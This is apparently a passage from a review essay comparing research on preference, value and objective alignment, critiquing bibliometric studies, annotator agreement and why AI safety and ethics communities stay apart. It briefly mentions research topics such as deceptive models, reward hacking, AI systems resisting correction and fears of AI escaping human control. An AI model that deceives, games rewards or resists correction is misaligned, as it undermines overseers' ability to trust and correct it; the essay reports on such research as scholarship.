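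We can't infer from the absence of objective alignment in this corpus how much of it NLP researchers do, because every stage of the selection made such work less likely to be included. A paper on deceptive models that used the word "alignment" but none of the other keywords would have been excluded at the first stage. In the second, Dönmez and Falenska dropped a cluster of 27 papers on agents, environments and sequential decisions, which would probably have included an experiment like the maze runner. In the third, they removed purely technical work. Researchers also publish much of this work elsewhere. The goal misgeneralisation paper and the study of narrow fine-tuning by Betley and colleagues both appeared at ICML. The corpus does show that objective alignment is not part of what Dönmez and Falenska call sociotechnical alignment.

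### How much preference tuning is missing?

The ACL Anthology does not cover the main machine learning conferences, where DPO itself appeared. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts main-track papers at five large AI conferences. By its figures, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted about 33,000 papers between 2022 and 2025, nearly as many as the 37,260 entries in the ACL search, even though the Anthology also includes workshop papers. The gap is also growing, as ICLR (2026) reports 5,357 accepted papers for its 2026 conference, compared with 3,704 the year before.

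No one seems to have published a count of preference-tuning papers at these conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban's nearest figures are for language models in general, which were a topic of 944 papers across the five conferences in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

The 211 papers in BERTopic's preference cluster make up 0.6% of the 34,135 English abstracts in the ACL search. As a crude estimate, the same rate would add about 200 more papers from the three machine learning conferences. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because the cluster excludes papers that matched only one keyword or that BERTopic could not place, and because new training methods are a natural subject for a machine learning conference.

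Dönmez and Falenska kept their 75 papers on preferences because those papers had a social side. They removed 206 technical papers and did not search machine learning conferences, so preference tuning as a whole probably has much less to do with social questions than the papers they kept. Their corpus may therefore make preference alignment look closer to value alignment than it is.

Other methods may also be displacing preference tuning. According to *Paper Espresso* (2026), RLHF featured in about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers in its collection in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65% featured group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. *Paper Espresso* interprets this as a move away from human preferences and towards rewards based on what a program can verify, such as whether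 the answer to a maths problem is correct.

The interpretation is plausible, but the figures alone don't establish it. GRPO works with any reward, including one from a model trained on human preferences. The field is also expanding so quickly that the number of preference-tuning papers could be growing even as their share falls. If the shift is real, a corpus that ends in August 2025 may be one that covers preference tuning near its peak. Training a model to solve maths problems correctly involves no human preferences, but it would still count as alignment under Task Reliability, the broad ideal that Jha and colleagues describe. A later count could therefore show preference alignment shrinking even as research on making models do what their developers want kept growing.

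## Does research on human values form a literature of its own?

Researchers use the phrase "value alignment" for at least two bodies of work. In the technical one, they train systems on people's preferences and treat those preferences as a proxy for human values. In the other, philosophers, social scientists and some computer scientists ask which values a system should respect, and whose. Existing reviews suggest that this second body of work is scattered across several fields and does not form a single community.

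Even philosophers use the phrase loosely. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, calls it an influential concept in AI ethics and gives a standard definition that covers both the goals AI systems pursue and the values they encode, which combines objective alignment with value alignment. Civil servants use it differently. *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), describes a review to identify institutional changes that would help AI-enabled services meet a standard drawn from the ethics code for Canadian public servants.

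### What do technical papers mean by "values"?

The most direct evidence on the technical literature is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. For this study, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment to identify each paper's assumptions about human values.

They began with four seed papers, each with more than 1,000 citations: the InstructGPT paper, an earlier paper led by Christiano on learning from human preferences, and two from Anthropic on training a helpful and harmless assistant. They collected 576 papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited the seeds and met criteria based on the phrase "value alignment". They then discarded papers that used the term only in passing.

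Two of the five annotators read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, each with two possible answers plus "not applicable". Smart and colleagues had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss human values, and added one of the questions, whether a paper defines values, when a first reading showed that few did.

| What the papers do | Share | Agreement between annotators | Kappa |
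|---|---|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Let preferences stand for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Name no group whose values they mean | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Describe values without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treat values as fixed | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

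Utility maximisation means scoring how good each outcome is and choosing the one with the highest score. Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences.

Smart and colleagues trace the reliance on preferences to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. They contrast this with the anthropologist David Graeber's distinction between several meanings of "value". In the economic sense, the value of a thing is how much people would give up to get it. In the sociological sense, values are ideas about what is good, proper or desirable in human life. Asking people to pick the better of two answers measures something closer to the first, while ethics-oriented research is mostly about the second. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a brief from an ethics institute in Munich, Li (2026) also finds that work on value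 alignment tends to treat preferences as concrete forms of values, and reports that philosophers increasingly object.

Some of the 94 papers do not use human preferences. The researchers considered human judges unreliable, slow or expensive, and replaced them with language models or simulated people. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans".

The sample also contains research on objective alignment. One paper, on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one, has a passage headed "No need to solve human values". It assumes that a superhuman AI researcher can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling any hard philosophical questions, so it leaves the problem of human values for later. A search for "value alignment" can therefore return all three kinds of alignment research.

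### How reliable are these percentages?

The kappa of 0.22 on whether a paper defines values is low partly because one answer was much more common than the other, which makes chance agreement likely. Two annotators who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree on 67% of them, only a little less than the actual 75%. Smart and colleagues also report a version of kappa that treats the answers as equally likely, which gives 0.50.

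The disagreement still makes the 79% less precise than it looks. If it is the share of "no" answers among all the annotators' readings, then with 75% agreement, both annotators found no definition in about two thirds of the papers, both found one in about 9%, and they disagreed about the remaining quarter. The true figure could then be anywhere from 67% to 91%, depending on who was right about the disputed papers. Most of these papers probably do not define values, but the data do not reliably show which ones do.

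The same calculation gives at least 75% for papers that use preferences as a proxy for values, so that finding is more reliable. The 91% figure for papers that name no group is harder to interpret. If 91% of the answers were "no", two annotators could have disagreed on at most 18% of the papers, yet the reported disagreement is 20%. Smart and colleagues discussed and settled some disagreements, so they may have calculated the two figures at different stages.

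The last two rows of the table deserve very little weight, because the annotators disagreed about nearly half of the papers. Agreement was no better, at 54%, on whether a paper treats value as one thing or many. That question is inherently hard to judge. Smart and colleagues consider Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values to be ultimately about a single value, because people rank their values to resolve conflicts between them, but it is just as reasonable to say that the theory contains several conflicting values.

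The paper also reports an average agreement of about 85%, but the 15 agreement rates in its own table average 70%. It reports that 29 papers gave the number of human raters and that 77% of papers with human raters did not. Both figures can be right only if 126 papers had human raters, but the sample contained 94 papers. According to the chart captions, the answers are aggregated across annotators, so some of the "shares of papers" may be shares of annotators' readings instead.

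### What happens if the sample starts with preference tuning?

All four seed papers are about training models on human preferences. People who cite them are likely to be using, improving or criticising those methods, so a sample built from those citations will contain a lot of work on preferences. RLHF trains a model to maximise a reward, so a paper using it counts as utility maximisation almost automatically. Smart and colleagues say the 87% for utility maximisation is unsurprising for this reason. That figure and the 82% for preferences therefore mostly show how much of the sample is about preference tuning.

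How they narrowed the sample may have strengthened this effect. They ranked the 576 papers by citations and limited the number they annotated, partly to save time. If they favoured the most cited papers, they probably favoured work on popular training methods over philosophy.

Dönmez and Falenska selected NLP papers with a social side, and their sample gives a different impression. They list theories that researchers widely use to define or measure values, norms and morals, including moral foundations theory from psychology, Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, and principles of medical ethics such as autonomy and justice. Having a theory is not quite the same as having a definition, but researchers who use one do more than equate values with what people click on.

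The finding about definitions depends less on the choice of seeds. Smart and colleagues had already removed papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, so most of the remaining papers did not define a concept they were supposed to be about. This is good evidence that researchers can adopt the label without engaging with the subject. It is not evidence about what ethicists write, because the sample could not include those who never cite the InstructGPT paper or the other three seeds.

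### What happens if the sample starts with the phrase?

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) searched the Scopus database by term rather than starting from particular papers. They used terms related to value alignment and human preferences, and later added virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems. The search found 734 computer science papers published up to November 2023. Screening left 128, and they added 44 from the reference lists, for a total of 172. They labelled passages by content in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then in the full text of 85.

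They grouped the labels into six themes:

- what motivates research on value alignment, and which approaches it takes
- the difficulty of expressing priorities and putting ethical theories into practice
- how values depend on context, change over time and combine across people
- how humans and machines learn values and reason with them
- how humans and AI agents work together
- how to design and test value-aligned systems

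Concern about advanced AI is prominent in this literature. About a quarter of the 172 papers cited Bostrom, often for his work on superintelligence when explaining why value alignment matters. Other recurring concerns were reward hacking and AI systems that resist correction, both topics in objective alignment.

McKinlay and colleagues also found that most work was technical. The most prominent method was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two others introduced in 2016. A person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. McKinlay and colleagues say that this method "has evolved into" RLHF. The two are related, since both learn a reward from people, but the Christiano paper on learning from preferences is a more direct ancestor of RLHF for language models.

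They report no citation count for preference-tuning papers. The closest substitute is a list of the three papers that supplied the most coded passages for each theme. It contains 14 different papers, including work by Gabriel on which principles AI should follow, but none of the four seed papers that Smart and colleagues used. So the two reviews of "value alignment" covered noticeably different literatures. Timing explains some of the difference, because a search that ended in November 2023 and included only final publications would have missed much of the work on language models.

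These papers often used the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues propose a distinction in which values are general and abstract, goals are what values lead someone to pursue in a particular situation, and preferences rank the available options in light of both. These correspond roughly to value, objective and preference alignment. If a paper doesn't distinguish the three ideas, someone labelling it later will struggle to do so.

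The review found that research on which values to choose was comparatively rare, but its design partly explains this. The Scopus search returned only papers tagged as computer science, though they could have other tags too. Only the 44 papers from reference lists were exempt from that filter. For the full coding, McKinlay and colleagues gave priority to implementation and left out papers that focused on governance, the moral status of AI or a single value, such as fairness. They deliberately included some papers on the choice of values. One person did all the coding, so we cannot tell how consistent the labels are.

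### What happens if the sample starts with ethics?

In *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025) collected 6,084 English-language articles from Web of Science, dated 2015 to 2025, whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained both "artificial intelligence" and some form of the word "ethics". They then analysed co-citation among authors, journals and works.

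The most cited author was Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, with 479 citations. Anna Jobin, who led a survey of AI ethics guidelines, had 337. Bostrom came third with 245 and Russell fifth with 212. The rest of the top 20 included the cardiologist Eric Topol, organisations such as UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and Thilo Hagendorff, a critic of ethics guidelines.

None of the people in the top 20 is known mainly for preference tuning. OpenAI appears with 143, but these are more likely to be references to ChatGPT or GPT-4 than to research on RLHF. The InstructGPT paper would normally appear under Ouyang, its first author.

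Ethicists may well read safety research, but the high positions of Bostrom and Russell don't prove it, because the citations are counted by author and not by work. Qiu and colleagues attribute all 245 of Bostrom's citations to *Superintelligence*, although the counts don't distinguish between his works. Russell also co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and many of his citations could come from authors who needed a definition of AI. The ranking is also unreliable. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of algorithms, appears twice under different initials, with counts of 164 and 97. His combined count of 261 could put him ahead of Bostrom.

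Bostrom's count is equivalent to about 4% of the articles on AI ethics, compared with a quarter of the papers in the value alignment review. The collections cover different years and the counting methods may differ, but the large gap suggests that "value alignment" in computer science has been influenced more by worries about advanced AI than AI ethics as a whole has.

Value alignment barely appears in the ethics map. Neither "alignment" nor "values" appears in the 20 leading keywords or in the labels of the ten keyword clusters that Qiu and colleagues list in detail. Those clusters include medical ethics, autonomous vehicles, robot ethics, and cheating in higher education. A smaller cluster on machine ethics and moral agency contains some work on aligning AI with human values. In the co-citation map of individual works, the leading clusters are algorithmic bias, generative AI and large language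 models.

Qiu and colleagues report a modularity of 0.86 for both authors and works, and treat values above 0.3 as a sign of distinct communities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they removed links from their networks to make the maps easier to read. The keyword network, for instance, has 347 links among 297 keywords. Networks with so few links divide into clusters almost regardless of what they contain.

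Their search also brought in articles that have little to do with the ethics of AI. The medical journal *BMJ Open* had 98 articles, the second most of any journal. It publishes many plans for clinical studies, whose abstracts have a standard heading for ethics approval, so a plan to test an AI tool for reading scans would match the search even if it raised no ethical question about AI. The restriction to journal articles excluded most conference papers, including much of the work at FAccT and AIES, the two ethics conferences closest to machine learning. Researchers there may cite preference tuning more often than those who write for medical or education journals.

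### A community, a topic or a label?

The term "value alignment" is too broad to identify a literature. Depending on where a search starts, it finds mainly work on preference tuning, as in the sample that Smart and colleagues collected, or a mix of work on reward learning, machine ethics and concern about superintelligence, as in the review by McKinlay and colleagues.

AI ethics looks much more like a community, or perhaps several. It has its own journals and conferences, and its researchers often cite the same people. But most of these researchers write about hospitals, schools, bias or privacy, and only a minority seem to ask what values a general-purpose AI system should have.

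The people who do ask that question lack some things we would expect a community to share. McKinlay and colleagues found no standard scenarios for testing value-aligned systems. Authors usually invented a new simulation or reused one of their own, so their results were hard to compare. The review suggests that this is partly because researchers disagree over what value alignment means. Philosophers can form a community without benchmarks, but they would still need common reference points. Gabriel's work is probably the best candidate, since the InstructGPT paper cites him and both reviews of value alignment draw on his work. Yet he is not among the 20 most cited authors on the ethics map.

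Ethics-oriented value alignment is therefore best described as a topic that researchers study within AI ethics, philosophy, NLP and multi-agent systems. This judgement is based on content reviews and one co-citation map, none of which counted how often papers on the topic cite one another. A small community could also exist without appearing in any of these samples. If the topic is dispersed, however, a citation count that treats value alignment as one group measures a category the analyst created. Papers in that group could then cite one another rarely without being isolated.

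## How often do the three literatures cite one another?

We found no published study that counts citations between any two of preference, value and objective alignment, though our search was short and one may exist. Jha and colleagues report "citation homophily" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, but that figure comes from the paper's co-authorship network.

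The partial evidence is very uneven. In this table, "indirect" means evidence about a broader group of papers or about something other than citation counts.

| Citing literature | Cited literature | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Objective | About a quarter of 172 papers on value alignment cite Nick Bostrom | Measured, for one author |
| Objective | Value | 40% of safety papers refer to AI ethics | Indirect |
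| Value | Preference | 576 papers matching "value alignment" cite at least one of four preference-tuning papers | Measured, but only as a count without a rate |
| Preference | Value | Single examples only | Missing |
| Objective | Preference | A broad survey of alignment covers preference tuning at length | Indirect |
| Preference | Objective | Citations of methods that safety researchers invented | Missing |

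### Value and objective alignment

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to counting cross-citations. They used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to check the full text of 3,536 safety and ethics papers for references to the other field. The model found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

These percentages count papers that cite the other field at least once, so the share of citations that cross between the fields could be far smaller. If every safety paper has 50 references, and each reference has the same chance of being to an ethics paper, a chance of about 1% is enough for 40% of safety papers to cite ethics at least once. The same calculation for ethics papers, 25% of which cite safety, gives about 0.6%.

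The difference between 25% and 40% could also come from the length of the reference lists. If ethics papers had 30 references each and safety papers had 53, the two fields could cite each other at the same rate per reference and still produce these percentages. Without knowing the lengths, we can't tell how much of the difference reflects what researchers read.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had the model score how deeply each paper engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two, then scored 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with the model was modest (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not independent checks of the model. They report no separate check of whether a paper refers to the other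 field at all, though that question is easier and the model probably answered it more accurately.

The larger problem is that safety and ethics are much broader than objective and value alignment. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT, so a paper on facial recognition counts towards the 75% even though the goals of advanced AI are irrelevant to its topic. The safety papers include work on robustness and preference learning.

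The best evidence on value alignment itself comes from McKinlay and colleagues, who found that about a quarter of the papers they reviewed cited Bostrom. The influence goes beyond routine mentions of superintelligence. They observe that some authors define value alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, and think this definition probably comes from the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They also take from Eliezer Yudkowsky the problem of "unforeseen instantiation", which is that designers can't anticipate every situation an autonomous system will face. Computer scientists who write about value alignment seem to have read a fair amount of work on objective alignment.

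In *Whose Safety?*, 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Those conferences published 2.5% of all the papers in the collection, so we would expect about 54 safety papers there if subject made no difference. The low number reflects the small size of the conferences and isn't evidence that safety researchers avoid them. It also doesn't measure citations, since a paper at NeurIPS can cite one at FAccT.

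Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more similar in wording to ethics papers over time. This might reflect growing contact, but they note that AI writing tools could be making scientific papers sound more alike in general.

### Value and preference alignment

Smart and colleagues drew their sample from 576 papers that each met their criteria for "value alignment" and cited at least one of four works on preference tuning, so that total is close to a citation count.

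We can't calculate a rate from that number, because nobody counted the papers on value alignment that cite none of the four. The number may also include many preference-tuning papers that mention value alignment in passing. Their citations would be to other preference-tuning papers and would show no contact with ethics-oriented research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 91 papers in AI safety or AI ethics that engaged seriously with the other field's positions. Of these, 59 looked for common ground and 32 rejected the other field's way of framing the problem. Reward modelling, which includes preference learning, was a subject of 27 of the 91 papers (30%), compared with 10% of "disengaged" papers, which neither engaged with the other field nor combined the two fields' concerns. The figures for moral reasoning were almost the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety and ethics meet most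 directly in value alignment.

Even so, ten per cent of the disengaged papers is about 340, so more than nine in ten papers on reward modelling did not engage seriously with the other field.

There is no count of citations from preference tuning to ethics-oriented research on values. Preference-tuning papers often use the words "human values", but we can infer little from that about what their researchers read. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) begin the abstract of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* by calling alignment with human values critical for helpful and harmless language models. They then sort the methods by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property, with no main category for whose values a model learns. The InstructGPT paper cited Gabriel on that question, but one paper can't show how common such citations are.

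Low citation of philosophers may also be common across AI research. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, used a large academic database to trace AI's citations back to 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas more recent ones cited mathematics and computer science most. The study predates today's chatbots, so its figures don't cover current research. But it suggests that we should compare preference tuning with machine learning as a whole before we call it closed to philosophy.

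### Preference and objective alignment

This pair is the hardest to count, because people who worried about advanced AI helped to invent preference tuning. The four works that Smart and colleagues started from are shared ancestors of much of today's alignment research:

- Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour.
- Askell and colleagues (2021), at Anthropic, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.
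- Bai and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, used RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant.
- Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, used RLHF to make InstructGPT.

Some researchers have contributed to more than one of these literatures. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT.

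The result could depend on how we label these four papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preference-tuning papers make 10,000 references, of which 500 go to these four and 300 to other papers on objective alignment. If we label the four as preference alignment, 3% of the references go to objective alignment. If we label them as objective alignment because safety researchers wrote them, the share is 8%. Preference-tuning papers cite the four so often that a real count could shift just as much.

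Toner and Acharya made one such labelling decision when they counted reward learning as one of three areas of AI safety. Under their definition, a citation from robustness research to reward learning would count as a citation within safety, while under the definitions used here it might count as a citation between two kinds of alignment. It is probably best to put the four ancestors in their own category and report the results with and without them.

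The evidence is better for citations from objective alignment to preference tuning. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field with a strong emphasis on risks from advanced systems. It lists learning from feedback, which includes RLHF, as one of four main areas of alignment research, alongside learning under changed conditions, assurance and governance. It cites Christiano, Askell and Bai, as well as evidence that RLHF can fail to remove deceptive behaviour.

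But four of the survey's authors also wrote *Safe RLHF*, which proposes a preference-tuning method, so some of these citations are to work in their own specialty. The survey shows that people who worry about objectives can know preference tuning well, but it doesn't show how often such people cite it.

In the other direction, preference-tuning papers very frequently cite people who work on safety, but we don't know how often they cite work on whether a capable system will pursue the right goals. An engineer can use the training method from the 2017 paper without having read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

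### Method, motivation or criticism?

A useful count would record why each author cited a work. Citing a method is the weakest evidence of contact between communities, because a method can spread long after people stop discussing the problem it was meant to solve. For example, someone who cites Christiano for the training algorithm may be using it to shorten summaries rather than to study alignment.

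Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave a low integration score to papers that used the other field's techniques "purely as methodology", and a low engagement score to papers that merely cited the other field in their motivation or related work. By these standards, about 84% of the ethics papers that referred to safety were disengaged, as were about 87% of the safety papers that referred to ethics. If those scores are roughly right, most references between the two fields are borrowed techniques or passing mentions.

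Citing a work as motivation shows that an author knows about a problem and thinks readers will recognise it. Many papers on value alignment cite Bostrom in this way, then study how an agent should choose between two norms. These citations show that Bostrom influenced how researchers justify their work, but he may not have influenced the work itself.

Papers also cite work from another field to criticize it. Smart and colleagues, for example, cite InstructGPT and DPO while objecting to the use of preferences as a stand-in for values. Among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers rejected the other field's framing outright. One argument against the safety framing is that fears of losing control of AI assume that systems work better than they often do.

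I count criticism as contact between literatures, and usually as stronger contact than borrowing a method, since a critic normally has to understand the other side's claims. But criticism is poor evidence that two literatures build on each other. If most citations of preference-tuning papers in the value alignment literature were critical, and preference-tuning researchers rarely replied, a citation graph would connect the two literatures even though their researchers were making little progress together.

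### A small check of three reference lists

We did a small check of whether landmark works are cited across the three literatures. We looked for eight such works in one reference list from each literature: the review by McKinlay and colleagues for value alignment, the survey by Ji and colleagues for safety, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference-learning methods, for preference learning. A dash means that we did not check that combination.

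| Landmark work | Subject | Value: McKinlay and colleagues | Safety: Ji and colleagues | Preference: *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2017 | Learning from human preferences | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ouyang 2022 | InstructGPT | No | – | Yes |
| Rafailov 2023 | DPO | No | – | Yes |
| Gabriel 2020 | Which values AI should follow | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bender 2021 | Harms of large language models | No | Yes | – |
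| Amodei 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No | Yes | – |
| Hadfield-Menell 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hubinger 2019 | Trained systems that develop their own objectives | No | Yes | – |

The safety survey cites landmarks from all three literatures. The value alignment review cites Christiano and Bai, so it has some contact with preference tuning, but it omits both InstructGPT and DPO. The review's cut-off date probably explains part of this omission, but not all, because its reference list includes works from 2024 and 2025. The preference column shows only that a work on preference learning cites two famous papers in its own field, so it doesn't measure contact with the other literatures.

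A "no" is also weaker evidence than it looks. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers but list only 143 references, so some of the reviewed papers must be missing from the list. Those missing papers might cite InstructGPT even though the review does not.

The choice of landmarks also matters, and a different set of eight works could have given a very different impression. The value alignment review cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard, and a paper on designing AI systems that accept correction. Yet in the table it appears to have little contact with objective alignment, because it omits Amodei and Hubinger.

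Three reference lists could not give us a citation rate even if we filled every cell, because the table records whether a work appears in a list but not how long the list is. Ji and colleagues cite several hundred works, so they had far more chances to include each landmark than McKinlay and colleagues did. We also have only one list for each literature, so a single team's choices could explain any difference between the lists.

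The check probably also overstates contact. People who write surveys try to cover a whole field, and Ji and colleagues say that they chose a broad definition of alignment. People outside a specialism are also more likely to know its landmarks than its other works. An ordinary paper on a new version of DPO has less space and less reason to cite Gabriel or Bender. A fairer test would count all the references in a random sample of ordinary papers.

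### What do citation databases miss?

If a database does not include a document, we usually can't see what that document cites. Papers in the database may still cite it, but those references often appear as plain text with no link to a record. When a community's documents are missing, we therefore lose more of the citations it makes than of the citations it receives.

For objective alignment, the most serious gap in the database is the lack of forum posts. By our count, 11 of the first 200 entries in the alphabetical reference list of Ji and colleagues are posts on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, a related discussion site. None of the 143 entries in McKinlay and colleagues' list links to either site. They left such writing out because it may not get the same scrutiny as academic work. The database's omission of forums distorts the results for both pairs of literatures that include objective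 alignment. If a forum post discusses DPO or Gabriel's philosophy, the database has no record that its author read either.

Workshop papers create a similar problem. McKinlay and colleagues note that Scopus omits most workshops and many computer science conferences. They cite *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper about AI systems that accept correction. They could still find it through other papers' reference lists, but a count based only on Scopus records would probably miss the citations it makes to other works.

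Company reports matter most for links between preference and objective alignment, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do both kinds of research. At least seven of the same 200 entries are web pages or reports from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. The two Anthropic papers among the shared ancestors are listed as preprints, so a database limited to peer-reviewed publications could miss half of the shared ancestors.

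Including preprints solves that problem but can lead to double counting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* twice in their references, once as a 2023 preprint and once as a forthcoming journal article. They also list a 2024 article with a different title by the same five people in the same journal, which could well be the final version. A program that matches titles would merge the first two entries but count the third as a separate paper.

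Counting a paper twice also counts everything in its reference list twice. This would not change the relative rates if it happened equally in all three literatures, but preference-tuning researchers probably post more preprints than philosophers do, so more of their papers would be counted twice. In the invented matrix used earlier, entering every preference-tuning paper twice would raise the ratio for its citations of value alignment from 0.33 to 0.45. Duplicates are therefore most likely to distort the results for preference tuning and value alignment.

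The last gap is journals outside computer science, which publish much of the philosophy, law and social science about whose values AI should respect. A count limited to computer science, like the Scopus search by McKinlay and colleagues, omits most of this work. This mainly undercounts citations from value alignment work to the other two literatures. An engineer's paper that cites a philosopher is still in the database, but a philosopher's criticism of RLHF in a humanities journal is not.

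## Why do the communities stay apart, and should they be joined?

Nearly everything written about why alignment researchers stay apart concerns the split between safety and ethics. The proposed causes are differences in publication venues, funders, methods, and beliefs about which harms matter most. All are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much any of them contributes. Roytburg and Miller, for example, blame separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments, but they collected no data on funding or departments.

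### Where do they publish, and who pays?

Many safety researchers bypass academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says in the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is far too slow for research on the newest models. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities give him other reasons, including that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy.

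Many objective alignment researchers post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Neither an ethicist who publishes at FAccT nor an engineer who works on preference tuning would have an obvious way in. These practices may therefore separate objective alignment from both other kinds of research.

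The fullest account of AI safety's institutions is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, learns about effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums that shaped her career choice.

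Funding is also part of this account. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". The community also had other donors. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

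This explains well what holds safety researchers together, but less well what keeps them away from ethicists. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth, so we can't tell whether its conferences, funders and career paths work similarly. The study also appeared in a special issue with a critical stance, whose introduction argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Smart and colleagues repeat the study's conclusion that safety researchers favour a narrow set of technical solutions and ignore work from outside their discipline, but Ahmed co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support.

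Preference tuning gets its support from a different source, the companies that use it to make products. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who calls much alignment work "product development in disguise". Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Outsiders cannot cite unpublished papers, so company secrecy could explain some of the distance between preference and objective alignment.

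### Do they disagree about methods or about the world?

Safety and ethics researchers test systems differently. Roytburg and Miller contrast red-teaming, in which safety researchers attack a model to provoke dangerous failures, with the audits that ethics researchers use to find bias in a system and its social setting. The researchers' training also differs. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and safety to control theory and a community worried about human extinction. People with different backgrounds may struggle to judge each other's papers. But different methods can be a result of the split as well as a cause, since someone who fears deceptive AI has good reason to learn red-teaming.

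Bristow and colleagues think one root disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

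These are generalisations from published arguments, not survey results, and the same paper warns that many people fit neither description. The effects of beliefs and institutions are also hard to separate, because people who expect a takeover will look for funders and forums focused on that risk. Researchers could be surveyed on how likely they think a takeover is, and their answers compared with their co-authorship records. If beliefs still predicted collaboration among people with the same funders and conferences, new joint venues would probably do little to bring the communities together.

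### Does extreme risk distract from present harm?

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two older arguments lie behind the split, but don't try to settle either. One, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that safety research, by concentrating on unlikely catastrophes, takes limited talent, money and attention away from harms that people, especially in marginalised groups, are already suffering.

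The argument assumes that both causes draw on the same resources. This is doubtful for philanthropy, since many safety donors give because they worry about advanced AI and might never have funded research on bias. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence receives far more funding than work on everyday harms. She gives no figures, and Bristow and colleagues note that some safety researchers dispute the imbalance. Even a large imbalance would not show that one cause had taken money from the other.

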